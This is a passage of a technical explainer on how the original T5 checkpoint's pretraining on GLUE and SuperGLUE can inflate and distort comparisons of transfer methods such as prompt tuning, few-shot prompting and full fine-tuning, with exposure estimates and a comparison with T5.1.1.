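# When a pretrained checkpoint has already seen GLUE and SuperGLUE: how prior exposure distorts comparisons of transfer methods

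## GLUE, SuperGLUE and what it means for a model to have seen them

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and SuperGLUE are two collections of English language tasks that researchers have long used to score language models and to compare transfer methods, the ways of adapting a ready-made model to a new task. These comparisons assume that the model has not seen the task before, but some widely used models have. The best-known example is Google's T5 (2019), whose developers included labelled examples from both benchmarks in its training data. When a transfer method gets a high score with such a model, it may have taught the model the task or only recovered something the model had already learned.

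### The tasks and their splits

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh et al., 2018) collected nine tasks from existing datasets. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4 on them, above the 87.1 estimated for people without expert training. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) therefore assembled a harder set of eight tasks. It kept RTE unchanged from GLUE and reused a set of GLUE's pronoun puzzles in a new format. The headline score in both benchmarks is a plain average over the tasks.

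The items are mostly short. In MNLI, the largest GLUE task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "I hate pigeons" implies "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", so the right label is *entailment*. COPA, from SuperGLUE, is about causes and effects. Given "My body cast a shadow over the grass", a system has to pick the likelier cause from "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". In WiC it has to say whether a word has the same sense in two snippets, such as *board* in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". (It does not.)

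| Task | Benchmark | What a system has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | SuperGLUE | whether a text implies, contradicts or leaves open a claim it contains | 250 |
| COPA | SuperGLUE | which of two alternatives is the cause or effect | 400 |
| WSC | SuperGLUE | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 |
| WNLI | GLUE | a similar pronoun puzzle, recast as implication | 634 |
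| RTE | both | whether one text implies another | 2,500 |
| MRPC | GLUE | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | which proposed answers about a paragraph are true | 5,100 |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | whether a word has the same sense twice | 6,000 |
| STS-B | GLUE | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| CoLA | GLUE | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 |
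| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | yes or no to a question about a passage | 9,427 |
| SST-2 | GLUE | whether a film review sentence is positive | 67,000 |
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | 101,000 |
| QNLI | GLUE | whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 |
| QQP | GLUE | whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 |
| MNLI | GLUE | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 393,000 |

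MNLI has more than 1,500 times as many training examples as CB. The model's earlier training is likely to matter most on the smallest tasks, where a method has only a few hundred labeled examples to learn from.

Each dataset has three splits. Systems learn from the training split, and researchers use the development (or validation) split to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test split for the final score. Anyone can download the SuperGLUE test questions, but the organisers withhold the answers, so research groups have to upload their predictions to the benchmark's website to get a score. To prevent groups from tuning their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error, GLUE allows two uploads a day, and SuperGLUE allows two a day and six a month.

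Those limits make the test split awkward for research that needs many runs, and papers on transfer methods commonly report development scores instead. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced T5, reports development scores for every round of experiments except the last. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) reports them for SuperGLUE. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, often reports them because the model was too large for the test servers, though results were submitted for a few benchmarks, including SuperGLUE.

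Development answers are public, so keeping the test labels secret does not protect a development score from contamination. Researchers also tend to pick the best stage of a training run by its development score and then report that same score, which slightly inflates the results of every method. Some development splits are also very small. Raffel and colleagues count 56 examples in CB's, so each example is worth 1.8 points of accuracy. When they trained the same baseline ten times from scratch, its F1 score on CB (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) averaged 91.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2. A gap of two or three points between two methods on CB may therefore be due to chance.

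### Three ways to adapt a pretrained model

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, usually without labels. For T5, the developers blanked out 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and trained the model to supply them. They published the weights as a checkpoint, a saved state from which others can start their own experiments. Transfer is the learning that carries over from pretraining to a labelled task. Raffel and colleagues measured it using a baseline model with 220 million parameters, pretrained on web text alone. After further training on the tasks, the model averaged 71.4 on SuperGLUE, against 53.0 for the same model without pretraining.

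There are several ways to carry out the second stage. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, θ, to maximise log p_θ(y | x), summed over the training examples, where *x* is the input text and *y* is the correct answer, also as text. It usually gives strong scores, but it produces a separate copy of the whole model for each task.

Prompt tuning leaves θ frozen and trains a short list of vectors, P, which stands in front of the input. Lester and colleagues set it this objective:

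maximise over P: Σ log p_θ(y | [P; x]), with θ held fixed

Here [P; x] means the vectors of P followed by the model's vectors for the input tokens. Each training step computes how a small change in each number in P would alter the probability of the right answer, then updates only those numbers. P is called a *soft prompt* because its vectors need not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. For the largest T5, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers, while the model itself has 11 billion weights. Prompt tuning is one of several parameter-efficient methods, which train a small share of a model's weights or a few added ones.

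In few-shot prompting, the user writes some solved examples into the prompt in ordinary words, adds a new question and lets the model continue the text, without any further training. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. In other papers, "few-shot" can also mean training a model on a handful of labelled examples. Both approaches are promoted as needing very few labels for the task.

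Prompt tuning and few-shot prompting both leave the pretrained weights unchanged. If the developers trained those weights on the evaluated task, both methods benefit from that training before the experimenter supplies any labels.

### What a model may have seen

A model has "seen" a benchmark if its developers trained it, knowingly or not, on some part of that benchmark. It matters a good deal which part they used, as the COPA item about the shadow illustrates.

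In the worst case, the training data contain both the item and its answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of the web text behind T5, calls this input-and-label contamination. The item is then worthless as a test, because a model can return the stored answer. If the data contain the sentence about the shadow and the two alternatives but no answer, the damage is smaller and harder to judge. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a model may gain an advantage even from the input alone. Both cases count as test-set contamination, but *DCR* (2025), a proposal for quantifying contamination, puts them on separate levels.

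SuperGLUE's rules forbid entrants any use of the unlabelled test questions in developing a system. But a weaker form of exposure is hard to avoid. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in pretraining data, so a model may well have been trained on a passage without its question. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, call this raw text contamination.

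Now suppose that the training data contain COPA's 400 training items with their answers, but not the shadow item. Nothing from the evaluation has leaked, but the model has been trained on the task. This is task exposure, the kind that matters most for T5. *Task Contamination* (2023) describes the same situation and concludes that a test of such a model is in effect no longer zero-shot or few-shot. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) uses a broader definition, counting a task as contaminated once a model has seen any instance of it, from any dataset.

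SuperGLUE's own baselines give some support to the wider definition of "seen". Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each SuperGLUE task, and for some tasks they also tried training it on MNLI first. This extra step raised accuracy from 71.6 to 79.0 on RTE and from 83.6 to 90.4 on CB. MNLI is a separate GLUE dataset, but it requires the same sort of judgement. So removing SuperGLUE's examples from a checkpoint's training data does not make SuperGLUE new to it if GLUE's examples remain.

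The mildest exposure is to the task's format. A model's training data may contain no COPA items but many other questions with a premise and two numbered alternatives, or the instructions that annotators followed when they wrote the dataset. Sainz and colleagues call exposure to these instructions guideline contamination and advise researchers to consider it especially in zero-shot and few-shot tests. Besides making the task clearer, familiar patterns can let a model bypass the intended reasoning. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes how this can happen with new test items when their template is common enough in the training data.

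### Recall, learning and unequal inflation

A model with any of this exposure may retain the answer to a particular item, a skill such as judging whether one sentence implies another, or only the form of the expected output. The skill also works on sentences that were never in the training data.

A model's score can depend heavily on the form of its answers. T5 answers every question by generating text, and Raffel and colleagues count any output that is not a legal label as wrong, such as "hamburger" in response to an MNLI item. For STS-B, they convert the similarity score to a numeral, rounded to the nearest 0.2. A model that judged similarity perfectly but wrote "very similar" would score zero. A checkpoint that has already trained on STS-B examples in this format is likely to write numerals from the start, and an experimenter who has not checked its history could easily mistake that for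 an understanding of similarity.

Memorised answers can even lower a score that skill would raise. WNLI's development split repeats sentences from the training split with the opposite label, so a model that has memorised the training answers gets the development items wrong. One of the baselines that Wang and colleagues trained on all the GLUE tasks together scored 9.9 per cent on this split, although there are only two labels to choose from. Such cases are rare, and Raffel and colleagues left WNLI out of their development averages. More often, skill and memorised answers both raise the score. In *LeakScale* (2026), an experiment with SQL and Python problems, models that had trained on a family of problems still did better on it after the problems were reformulated, by an average of 6.3 points with one kind of reformulation and 4.1 with the other. Because the wording had changed, these gains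 cannot depend on matching the exact text.

It is hard to tell from a score whether a model recognised a task from its training or learned it from the examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues conceded that they did not know which GPT-3 does. They thought it probably varied by task, with invented puzzles such as unscrambling words closer to learning and translation closer to recognition. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later separated the two in experiments on three families of models. Models reached a fair accuracy by recognition alone, even from demonstrations without correct labels. Larger models and more demonstrations did not improve this recognition, but they did improve the ability to learn new pairings of inputs and labels. An ordinary few-shot score can reflect both recognition and learning.

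Prior exposure distorts a comparison between methods when it raises one method's score more than another's, which is called *unequal inflation* here. If it raised every score by the same amount, the absolute scores would be inflated but the differences between methods would stay the same. Suppose method A scores 80 and method B scores 70 on a checkpoint with no exposure. On an exposed checkpoint, A gains 1 point and B gains 15, so A scores 81 and B scores 85. Both scores are correct measurements, but anyone who has only the exposed checkpoint will recommend the wrong method. In general, the order reverses when the difference between the two gains, here 14 points, is larger than the original lead, here 10.

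Prior exposure probably helps methods that train very few parameters, or use very few labels, more than it helps full fine-tuning. These methods learn less during the experiment, so they have more to gain from what is already in the weights. Full fine-tuning on MNLI goes through 393,000 labelled examples, and an earlier pass over the same examples can hardly add much. The argument is weaker for CB, where full fine-tuning has only 250 examples and could benefit from earlier exposure too. Only experiments can show how large the difference is in practice.

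The evidence from comparisons between models is mixed. In *LeakScale*, the same controlled exposure raised accuracy on SQL problems more than three times as much for Gemma as for Mistral, while Mistral gained more on Python problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) likewise warns that one model's lead over another may come from greater exposure to the test task. However, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds that contamination rarely changes how models rank. This is more reassuring for people choosing between models than for people choosing between methods, because a leaderboard usually puts many models through one procedure, whereas a comparison of methods puts one model through several procedures that may depend on its earlier training to very different degrees.

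Exposure to the training split is not cheating. SuperGLUE's rules let entrants use nearly any public or private data as long as they name the datasets, and a team that includes the training split in pretraining is only using it earlier than competitors who fine-tune on it. Sainz and colleagues hold that such exposure leaves comparisons with other models developed on the same splits valid, but invalidates claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance. Their example is GPT-4, whose developers included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in its training data, so its GSM-8K score was not a zero-shot result. Angulo and colleagues argue more generally that prior access counts as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability.

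A leaderboard entry shows only that a system does well on the test items after whatever training the rules allow. A paper on transfer methods usually makes a stronger claim, such as that a method masters RTE from 32 labelled examples. If the checkpoint had already been trained on RTE's 2,500 examples, the 32 are only those the experimenter added. Parameter counts can mislead in the same way. A soft prompt of 20,480 numbers may be enough to elicit a skill that an 11-billion-parameter model learned in earlier training. That is a useful result, but it does not show that a prompt of that size could teach the skill to a model that lacked it.

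## How the original T5 came to be trained on GLUE and SuperGLUE

T5's developers deliberately mixed GLUE and SuperGLUE into pretraining and explained the decision in their paper. Doing so did not hurt performance after fine-tuning, and it let them monitor the model's task scores during pretraining. It was also easy, because T5 handles labelled tasks the same way as any other text.

### One format for every task

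T5 reads and writes plain text for every task, so each input has a short prefix that identifies the task. To judge a sentence from CoLA, the model receives "cola sentence: John made Bill master of himself." and must produce "acceptable". For translation, the prefix is "translate English to German:". Raffel and colleagues trained the model on every task with the same objective.

Unlabelled web text fits this format too. In the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", for example, the preparation code replaces "for inviting" and "last" with distinct markers and makes the missing words the target. A single batch can therefore mix web text with grammar judgements and German translations. Other multi-task systems of the time usually added a separate output network for each task, whereas T5 only needs the task's examples added to its pretraining data.

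The shared format also makes the examples of related tasks very similar. MNLI and CB inputs both put "hypothesis:" before one text and "premise:" before the other, and their format differs only in the prefix, "mnli" or "cb". Both tasks use "contradiction" as a label. Training on MNLI therefore also trains a model on the format of CB's examples.

For the pronoun puzzles in WSC, Raffel and colleagues put asterisks around the pronoun and trained the model to write the noun it refers to. They could use only the examples whose candidate noun was correct, because WSC does not supply the correct noun for the others. This removed roughly half of the training set, so they added about 1,000 puzzles from another dataset, Definite Pronoun Resolution.

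The T5 team never trained on WNLI because its training and validation examples overlap heavily with WSC's training set. They wanted to avoid leaking validation examples into the training data, a risk they considered greatest in their multi-task experiments. They guarded against this leakage but exposed the model to the benchmark tasks on purpose. That choice had a precedent in MT-DNN, which had trained on many tasks together before fine-tuning on each and had the best GLUE score when it came out.

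### How much of each dataset to mix in

Before combining multi-task training with fine-tuning, Raffel and colleagues tried to do without a separate fine-tuning stage. They trained one model on web text and all the tasks together, and then had to decide how often each dataset should come up. Too little of a task leaves the model undertrained on it, and too much makes the model memorise the training set. Their main rule samples each dataset in proportion to its size, up to a limit:

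r_m = min(e_m, K) / Σ min(e_n, K)

Here r_m is the probability that the next example comes from dataset *m*, e_m is the number of examples in that dataset, and the sum runs over all the datasets in the mixture. K caps the number of examples counted for any dataset. Without it, nearly every example would come from the web text, which is far larger than all the labelled datasets together. With K set to 2¹⁹, the web text counts as 524,288 examples, while MNLI, which is smaller, counts in full.

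No single value of K suited every task. The SuperGLUE score was highest (69.95) with the smallest limit tested (2¹⁶), but English-to-French translation did best with the largest (2²¹). Sampling every dataset equally often was much worse and lowered the SuperGLUE score to 63.37, probably because the model overfitted the small tasks and trained too little on the large ones. None of the mixtures matched the usual procedure of pretraining on web text and then fine-tuning, which scored 71.36 on SuperGLUE.

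Adding a fine-tuning stage after the multi-task training closed the gap. Raffel and colleagues compared five procedures, all with the 220-million-parameter baseline model and the same total number of training steps. The multi-task mixtures used K = 2¹⁹.

| Training procedure | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text, then fine-tuning | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| Multi-task training, no separate fine-tuning | 81.42 | 67.30 |
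| Multi-task pretraining, then fine-tuning | 83.11 | 71.03 |
| Leave-one-out multi-task pretraining, then fine-tuning on the omitted task | 81.98 | 71.68 |
| Pretraining on labelled tasks only, then fine-tuning | 79.93 | 65.36 |

### What full fine-tuning gained from exposure

Across the ten baseline runs, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.235 points on GLUE and 0.416 on SuperGLUE. The model with multi-task pretraining scored 0.17 points lower than the baseline on GLUE and 0.33 lower on SuperGLUE. Both gaps are smaller than one standard deviation, so including the tasks in pretraining gave no measurable advantage over pretraining on web text alone.

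However, this comparison changes two things at once, because each labelled example replaces some web text when the number of training steps is fixed. Judging by the sizes of the labelled datasets, only about 15 per cent of the examples in the multi-task mixture would have been web text with the limit at 524,288. Removing the web text altogether lowered the score by 3.2 points on GLUE and 5.7 on SuperGLUE. Exposure to the tasks may therefore have helped the model while the loss of web text hurt it, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

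Leave-one-out training is a better control for this. For each task in the mixture, Raffel and colleagues pretrained a model on the rest of the mixture and then fine-tuned it on that task. Like the fully exposed model, these models were pretrained on plenty of labelled data, but none from the task used to evaluate them. The fully exposed model scored 1.13 points higher than they did on GLUE and 0.65 points lower on SuperGLUE.

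The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run. If the multi-task models vary as much as the baseline, that is about 0.33 on GLUE and 0.59 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE difference could easily be chance, but the GLUE difference is more than three standard deviations and is probably real. Nearly all of it comes from two of the smaller tasks. Leaving out GLUE's data lowered CoLA from 51.42 to 48.00 and RTE from 76.53 to 72.20, while the difference on one of MNLI's two validation sets was only 0.2 points. That fits the expectation that exposure matters most when there are few fine-tuning examples. CB, the smallest task, went the other way, with an F1 score of 81.69 with exposure and 86.76 without, but its results are too erratic for this to be much evidence.

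Leave-one-out training may also underestimate the value of exposure, because tasks closely related to the omitted one stay in the mixture. In these experiments, Raffel and colleagues treated GLUE as one task and SuperGLUE as another, fine-tuning on all of each benchmark's datasets together, so they presumably removed a whole benchmark at a time. If so, a model pretrained without GLUE still trained on RTE, which is also part of SuperGLUE, and a model pretrained without SuperGLUE still trained on MNLI, which helped prepare it for CB.

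Even so, both comparisons point to a small effect. Full fine-tuning gained nothing measurable on SuperGLUE and about one point at most on GLUE. Raffel and colleagues concluded more generally from the leave-one-out result that a model trained on a variety of tasks can still adapt to a new one.

### Why the released models used the mixture

The near tie was good enough for the final models, because Raffel and colleagues wanted the highest scores after fine-tuning and multi-task pretraining did not lower those scores. It also let them check progress during pretraining. A model that has only filled gaps in web text cannot answer a CoLA question in the required form, so developers have to fine-tune it before they can measure its performance on the task. Multi-task pretraining already includes inputs beginning "cola sentence:", so developers can test the model on the validation questions at any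 point, which is useful in a run of a million steps.

The final models came in five sizes. Raffel and colleagues suspected that larger models, trained for longer, would be more likely to overfit the small labelled datasets and might therefore need a larger proportion of web text. So in the mixing rule they counted the web text as 710,000 examples for the smallest model, rising to 133 million for the largest. They also capped the English-to-French and English-to-German translation datasets at one million examples each.

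The largest model averaged 88.9 on SuperGLUE's test set, up from a previous best of 84.6 and close to the estimated human score of 89.8. It set records on 18 of the 24 tasks in the paper. Google released the weights of all five models, so anyone who started from them was using a model already trained on the mixture, including GLUE and SuperGLUE.

### How often the models saw each labelled example

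Raffel and colleagues do not report how many times each labelled example appeared in pretraining, so the rough estimate below is our own, calculated from the settings they do report.

Each model trained for one million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, which makes about 2.05 billion sequences. PyPI's *T5* page, which documents the developers' code, confirms the million steps for the released checkpoints. Let N be the number of sequences, U the artificial size of the web text and L the total number of labelled examples after the caps. A dataset with *e* examples then supplies a share e / (U + L) of the sequences, and each of its examples comes up on average

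N × e / (U + L) ÷ e = N / (U + L) times.

Dataset size cancels out, so an example from CB appears as often as one from MNLI, although MNLI as a whole takes up far more of the training.

L is the sum of the training set sizes. The developers took their data from TensorFlow Datasets, a public catalogue that lists 392,702 training examples for MNLI. The other GLUE tasks, excluding WNLI, bring the total to about 950,000. SuperGLUE and the added pronoun puzzles contribute about 150,000. BoolQ accounts for 9,427 of these, according to TensorFlow's *super glue* page, and MultiRC for about 27,000, because T5 treats each proposed answer to a question as a separate example. The mixture also included about 287,000 news articles with summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), 88,000 reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) and 610,000 sentence pairs for translation into Romanian. Adding two million for the two capped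 translation datasets gives an L of about 4.1 million.

| Checkpoint | Parameters | Artificial size of the web text (U) | Labelled share of the mixture | Times each labelled example came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 710,000 | 85% | about 430 |
| Base | 220 million | 2,620,000 | 61% | about 300 |
| Large | 770 million | 8,660,000 | 32% | about 160 |
| 3B | 2.8 billion | 33,500,000 | 11% | about 55 |
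| 11B | 11 billion | 133,000,000 | 3% | about 15 |

The calculation assumes that each sequence holds one example and that every labelled dataset except the two capped ones entered at full size. But Raffel and colleagues packed several examples into one 512-token sequence where they could, and a typical MNLI pair takes only a few dozen tokens, so the figures in the last column are best read as lower bounds. If the GLUE and SuperGLUE copies of RTE both went in at full weight, its examples would have come up twice as often as the rest. The figure for Base would fall by about 6 per cent, and the figure for 11B by less than 1 per cent, if the true value of L were 10 per cent higher.

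By these rough figures, most of the examples in the pretraining mixture for Small and Base were labelled. The usual picture of T5 as a model of web text with a few tasks added fits the 11B checkpoint, but not these two. During Base's pretraining, the 250 training examples in CB would have appeared about 75,000 times in total.

The table also shows a problem for studies that use the original T5 to measure how a transfer method improves with model size. The smaller checkpoints saw each labelled example many more times than the larger ones, so size and exposure change together. Prior exposure could favour either the smaller or the larger checkpoints, since a larger model may retain more from each pass.

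### The comparison at full length

The 220-million-parameter model in the earlier comparison trained for 524,288 steps on batches of 128 sequences. By the same calculation, it processed each labelled example only about 19 times. The released Base checkpoint has the same number of parameters but had about 16 times as much exposure, so the near tie in the shorter experiment does not show how the additional exposure affected it.

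In one full-length comparison, Raffel and colleagues trained the baseline on about a trillion tokens of web text, the same amount of pretraining that the released models received, and compared it with the released Base model. Base scored 1.2 points higher on GLUE (85.97 against 84.80) and 1.7 points higher on SuperGLUE (75.64 against 73.90).

Exposure accounts for at most part of that lead. Base was also pretrained to fill longer gaps in the web text, three tokens on average, and Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task separately instead of on a whole benchmark at once. In their shorter experiments, the longer gaps alone had raised GLUE by 0.2 points and SuperGLUE by 1.2. If that gain carried over to the longer runs, all the other changes together, including exposure, added about one point on GLUE and half a point on SuperGLUE. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to have gained very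 little from exposure, even after some 300 passes over the labelled data.

### What the experiments leave open for frozen models

Fine-tuning in these comparisons always updated the whole model. Raffel and colleagues did test adapters, small trainable layers added to a mostly frozen model, but only on the baseline pretrained on web text, so their experiments don't show how exposure affects a method that freezes the pretrained weights.

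The full fine-tuning result cannot replace that missing test, because full fine-tuning can make up for a lack of earlier exposure in a way that training a few vectors may not.

One row of the comparison suggests how much an exposed model can do with its weights fixed. The multi-task model without separate fine-tuning scored 81.42 on GLUE, only 1.9 points below the standard procedure. At evaluation, only the prefix and the layout of the input indicated which task to perform. A prefix such as "cola sentence:" is in effect a prompt of a few tokens, and it was enough to make this model use a skill it had already learned. A soft prompt trained on such a model would only have to reproduce the effect of the prefix, which is much easier than prompting a model pretrained on web text alone, for which the prefix has no trained meaning.

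The score is somewhat inflated, because Raffel and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each task separately, so it does not come from a single set of weights. The model was further behind on SuperGLUE, scoring 67.30 against 71.36. But a model fine-tuned on GLUE without pretraining reached only 66.22, so the exposed weights clearly encoded much of what the benchmarks test.

### T5.1.1, the version without labelled tasks

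Google later released a second family of checkpoints, T5.1.1, pretrained on web text alone. The *Models* page for T5X, Google's newer T5 software, lists the available checkpoints and recommends T5.1.1 for most research and the original T5 for reproducing earlier work. It also states that the original T5's pretraining included GLUE and SuperGLUE.

For a time, though, many users had only the original T5. Hugging Face runs a widely used library and website for sharing models. *T5 Finetuning Tips*, an early post on its forum, confirmed that the T5 checkpoints available there had undergone multi-task training. It added that T5.1.1 was not available because it was not an obvious improvement. That was a reasonable view for someone planning to fine-tune the whole model, but the post did not discuss whether the difference in training data might matter for other methods.

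The original T5 can attempt a GLUE task without further fine-tuning if the input has the right prefix. According to Hugging Face's *t5 v1 1 xxl* page, T5.1.1 has to be fine-tuned before it is usable on a task, because it has had no supervised training. LM-adapted T5.1.1 was trained further from the T5.1.1 weights on ordinary text, so it has not seen the labelled mixture either.

This makes T5.1.1 the natural choice for checking a result obtained with the original T5. However, T5X lists four differences between the two models besides the labelled data.

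The first is in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. The original T5 multiplies the vector *x* by a matrix, sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix:

ReLU(xW₁) W₂

T5.1.1 uses a variant called GEGLU, which computes two versions of the intermediate result and multiplies them together, element by element:

(GELU(xW₁) ⊙ xV) W₂

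GELU is a smoother variant of ReLU, and V is an additional weight matrix. One version acts as gates that control how much of the other passes through.

The developers also turned off dropout during pretraining. Dropout discourages overfitting by setting a random share of the model's internal values to zero at each training step (10 per cent in the original baseline). T5X reports that pretraining without dropout improved quality, but advises users to turn it back on for fine-tuning.

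T5.1.1 also uses separate matrices to turn input tokens into vectors and to score candidate output tokens, whereas the original T5 uses one matrix for both. Training can therefore adjust a token's input vector without changing the weights used to score that token as an output.

Finally, T5.1.1 replaces the 3B and 11B models with XL and XXL, which have longer token vectors, narrower feed-forward layers and fewer attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another). The longer token vectors directly affect prompt tuning, because each vector in a soft prompt must be as long as a token vector. A prompt of five vectors has 5,120 trainable numbers for the original 11B model, at 1,024 per vector, and four times as many, 20,480, for XXL.

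If prompt tuning scores higher on the original T5 than on T5.1.1, exposure to GLUE and SuperGLUE is the most obvious explanation, but other differences between the models could also contribute. A cleaner test would pretrain two models of the same design, one with the labelled tasks and one without, and then tune a prompt for each. Raffel and colleagues trained such a pair, the baseline and its multi-task counterpart, but compared them only after full fine-tuning.

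## Prompt tuning on a checkpoint that had not been trained on the tasks

Lester and colleagues used T5.1.1 throughout the paper that introduced prompt tuning. They list the removal of all labelled data from pretraining as its first improvement over the original T5. Their 2021 SuperGLUE scores therefore did not benefit from SuperGLUE examples in the model's pretraining. The scores show how well soft prompts work with weights trained only on web text, and they provide a baseline for later results on the original T5.

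### Why a gap-filling model is hard to prompt

T5.1.1 learned by span corruption, the gap-filling task that also makes up the unlabelled part of the original T5's training. Markers called sentinels replace the missing words in the input and separate them in the target. During pretraining, the model never sees an input sentence without gaps. Every target begins with a sentinel, so the model is never trained to write an ordinary sentence either.

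Full fine-tuning easily stops the model from writing sentinels, because it changes the weights of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the output. Prompt tuning leaves the decoder unchanged. The soft prompt enters through the encoder, the half that reads the input, and can affect the output only through what the decoder receives from the encoder. Lester and colleagues therefore suspected that it would be hard to stop the model from writing sentinels with a prompt.

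They compared three settings. The first used T5.1.1 as released. The second used the same model but put a sentinel before every correct answer, so that SuperGLUE's targets looked more like those of pretraining. In the third, which they called LM adaptation, they trained the model for up to 100,000 more steps to continue ordinary text from its beginning, as GPT-3 does. This extra training happens once and, according to Hugging Face's *Google's T5 Version 1.1* page, involves no labelled tasks. The resulting model then stays frozen for every task.

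The original T5 should have much less trouble with sentinels, because the labelled part of its pretraining paired ordinary sentences with ordinary answers such as "acceptable". Translation and summarisation examples would have taught it to write normal text just as well as GLUE examples did. So if the original T5 responds to prompts better than unadapted T5.1.1, part of the reason may be that it can write normal text. LM-adapted T5.1.1 can too, so comparing the original T5 with that checkpoint is a better way to judge what exposure to the tasks adds.

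### The experiment

In the default setting, Lester and colleagues used the model adapted for 100,000 steps and a prompt of 100 vectors. They initialized some of the vectors with the model's embeddings of the task's labels, such as "entailment", and the rest with embeddings of common words. They trained one prompt per SuperGLUE task for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.3, and repeated each run three times. The scores come from the development sets. A full-length run processes 960,000 examples, which for CB means 3,840 passes through its 250 training examples.

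They also left out the prefix that normally identifies the task for T5, so the prompt alone had to convey what to judge and which words to answer with.

The baselines were T5.1.1 models fully fine-tuned either on each task separately or on all the SuperGLUE tasks together, and training on the tasks together gave the stronger baseline. The recipe behind the original T5's SuperGLUE entry could not be used because it includes labelled tasks in pretraining. The search for good settings was about equally thorough, with 40 trials for prompt tuning and 37 for single-task fine-tuning. The starting weights differed slightly because only prompt tuning used the adapted model, but neither version had been trained on the tasks.

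### The gap closes at 11 billion parameters

Prompt tuning clearly trailed full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as size increased. It caught up only at XXL, with 11 billion parameters, where it matched even the stronger baseline. Five prompts trained on the frozen XXL model averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE. Their average accuracy on CB was 99.3 per cent, or about two mistakes in 280 answers. A model of this size evidently learns most of what SuperGLUE tests by training on web text, and a prompt can elicit it.

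Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, explain the pattern by suggesting that a larger model needs less of a "push" to perform a task. The experiments with shorter prompts fit this explanation. A single-vector prompt was far too short for most model sizes, but XXL still scored well with one, which has just 4,096 trainable parameters. The Small model does much worse with its default prompt, which has 51,200, so a shortage of trainable parameters can't be the main reason small models perform poorly.

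Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026), soft prompts took 118 training iterations to fit a set of GSM8K problems with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 7 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the two models were also trained on different data, so the difference in iterations can't be attributed to size alone.

Without LM adaptation, the results no longer improved steadily with size. Small outperformed the larger Base, Large and XL models. On many tasks, the larger three never learned to produce a legal label and scored zero. This is unlikely to be chance, because the three runs at each size gave nearly the same result. XXL again did well in every setting, and adaptation improved it only modestly.

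The mid-sized models most often copied part of the input or returned nothing, which was not quite what Lester and colleagues had predicted. Putting a sentinel in front of the correct answers hardly helped, though it should have solved the problem if the only obstacle had been an unwanted marker at the start of the output. An empty answer makes some sense from a model trained to fill gaps when the input has none. Whatever the exact cause, training the models to continue ordinary text for 100,000 steps fixed the failures at every size. That is a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining, and shorter adaptation generally helped less.

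An answer in the wrong form counts as wrong, so a low score in the unadapted setting is weak evidence that a model cannot judge entailment or resolve a pronoun.

Hand-written prompts also work poorly on the adapted models. Lester and colleagues tried the text prompts from the GPT-3 paper and got scores far below those of GPT-3 models of comparable size. T5's shorter input length and different training data may explain some of the gap. Models that have trained on GLUE, by contrast, need only a two-word prefix to start the task. Lester and colleagues had to train each soft prompt for the adapted T5.1.1 on the task's labelled examples, from 250 for CB to about 100,000 for ReCoRD.

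Some of that learning seems to concern the form of the answer. When Lester and colleagues looked up the words closest to the trained vectors, they often found the task's labels. This was partly because they had started some vectors at those labels, but labels also turned up near prompts started from random numbers. The original T5 already associates each task with its labels, so a prompt for it could work without learning them.

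An unexposed checkpoint also made it possible to test transfer between tasks. Lester and colleagues trained a prompt on QQP's pairs of questions and applied it without further training to MRPC's pairs of news sentences. The prompt scored 76.3 per cent, against 73.1 for full fine-tuning on QQP. The two methods scored nearly the same when trained on MRPC and tested on QQP. When they were trained on SQuAD and tested on questions from school textbooks, prompt tuning led by 12.5 points of F1. The original T5 had trained on QQP, MRPC and SQuAD, so on that checkpoint the test on MRPC would have partly measured what the model had already learned from MRPC.

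### What it costs to learn a task through a prompt

The XXL result has attracted the most attention, but for judging exposure the smaller models matter more, because many research groups can only afford to experiment with those. *Delta Tuning* (2022) compared several methods on more than 100 tasks, using the LM-adapted checkpoints that Lester and colleagues had released. Prompt tuning did very badly at the Base size:

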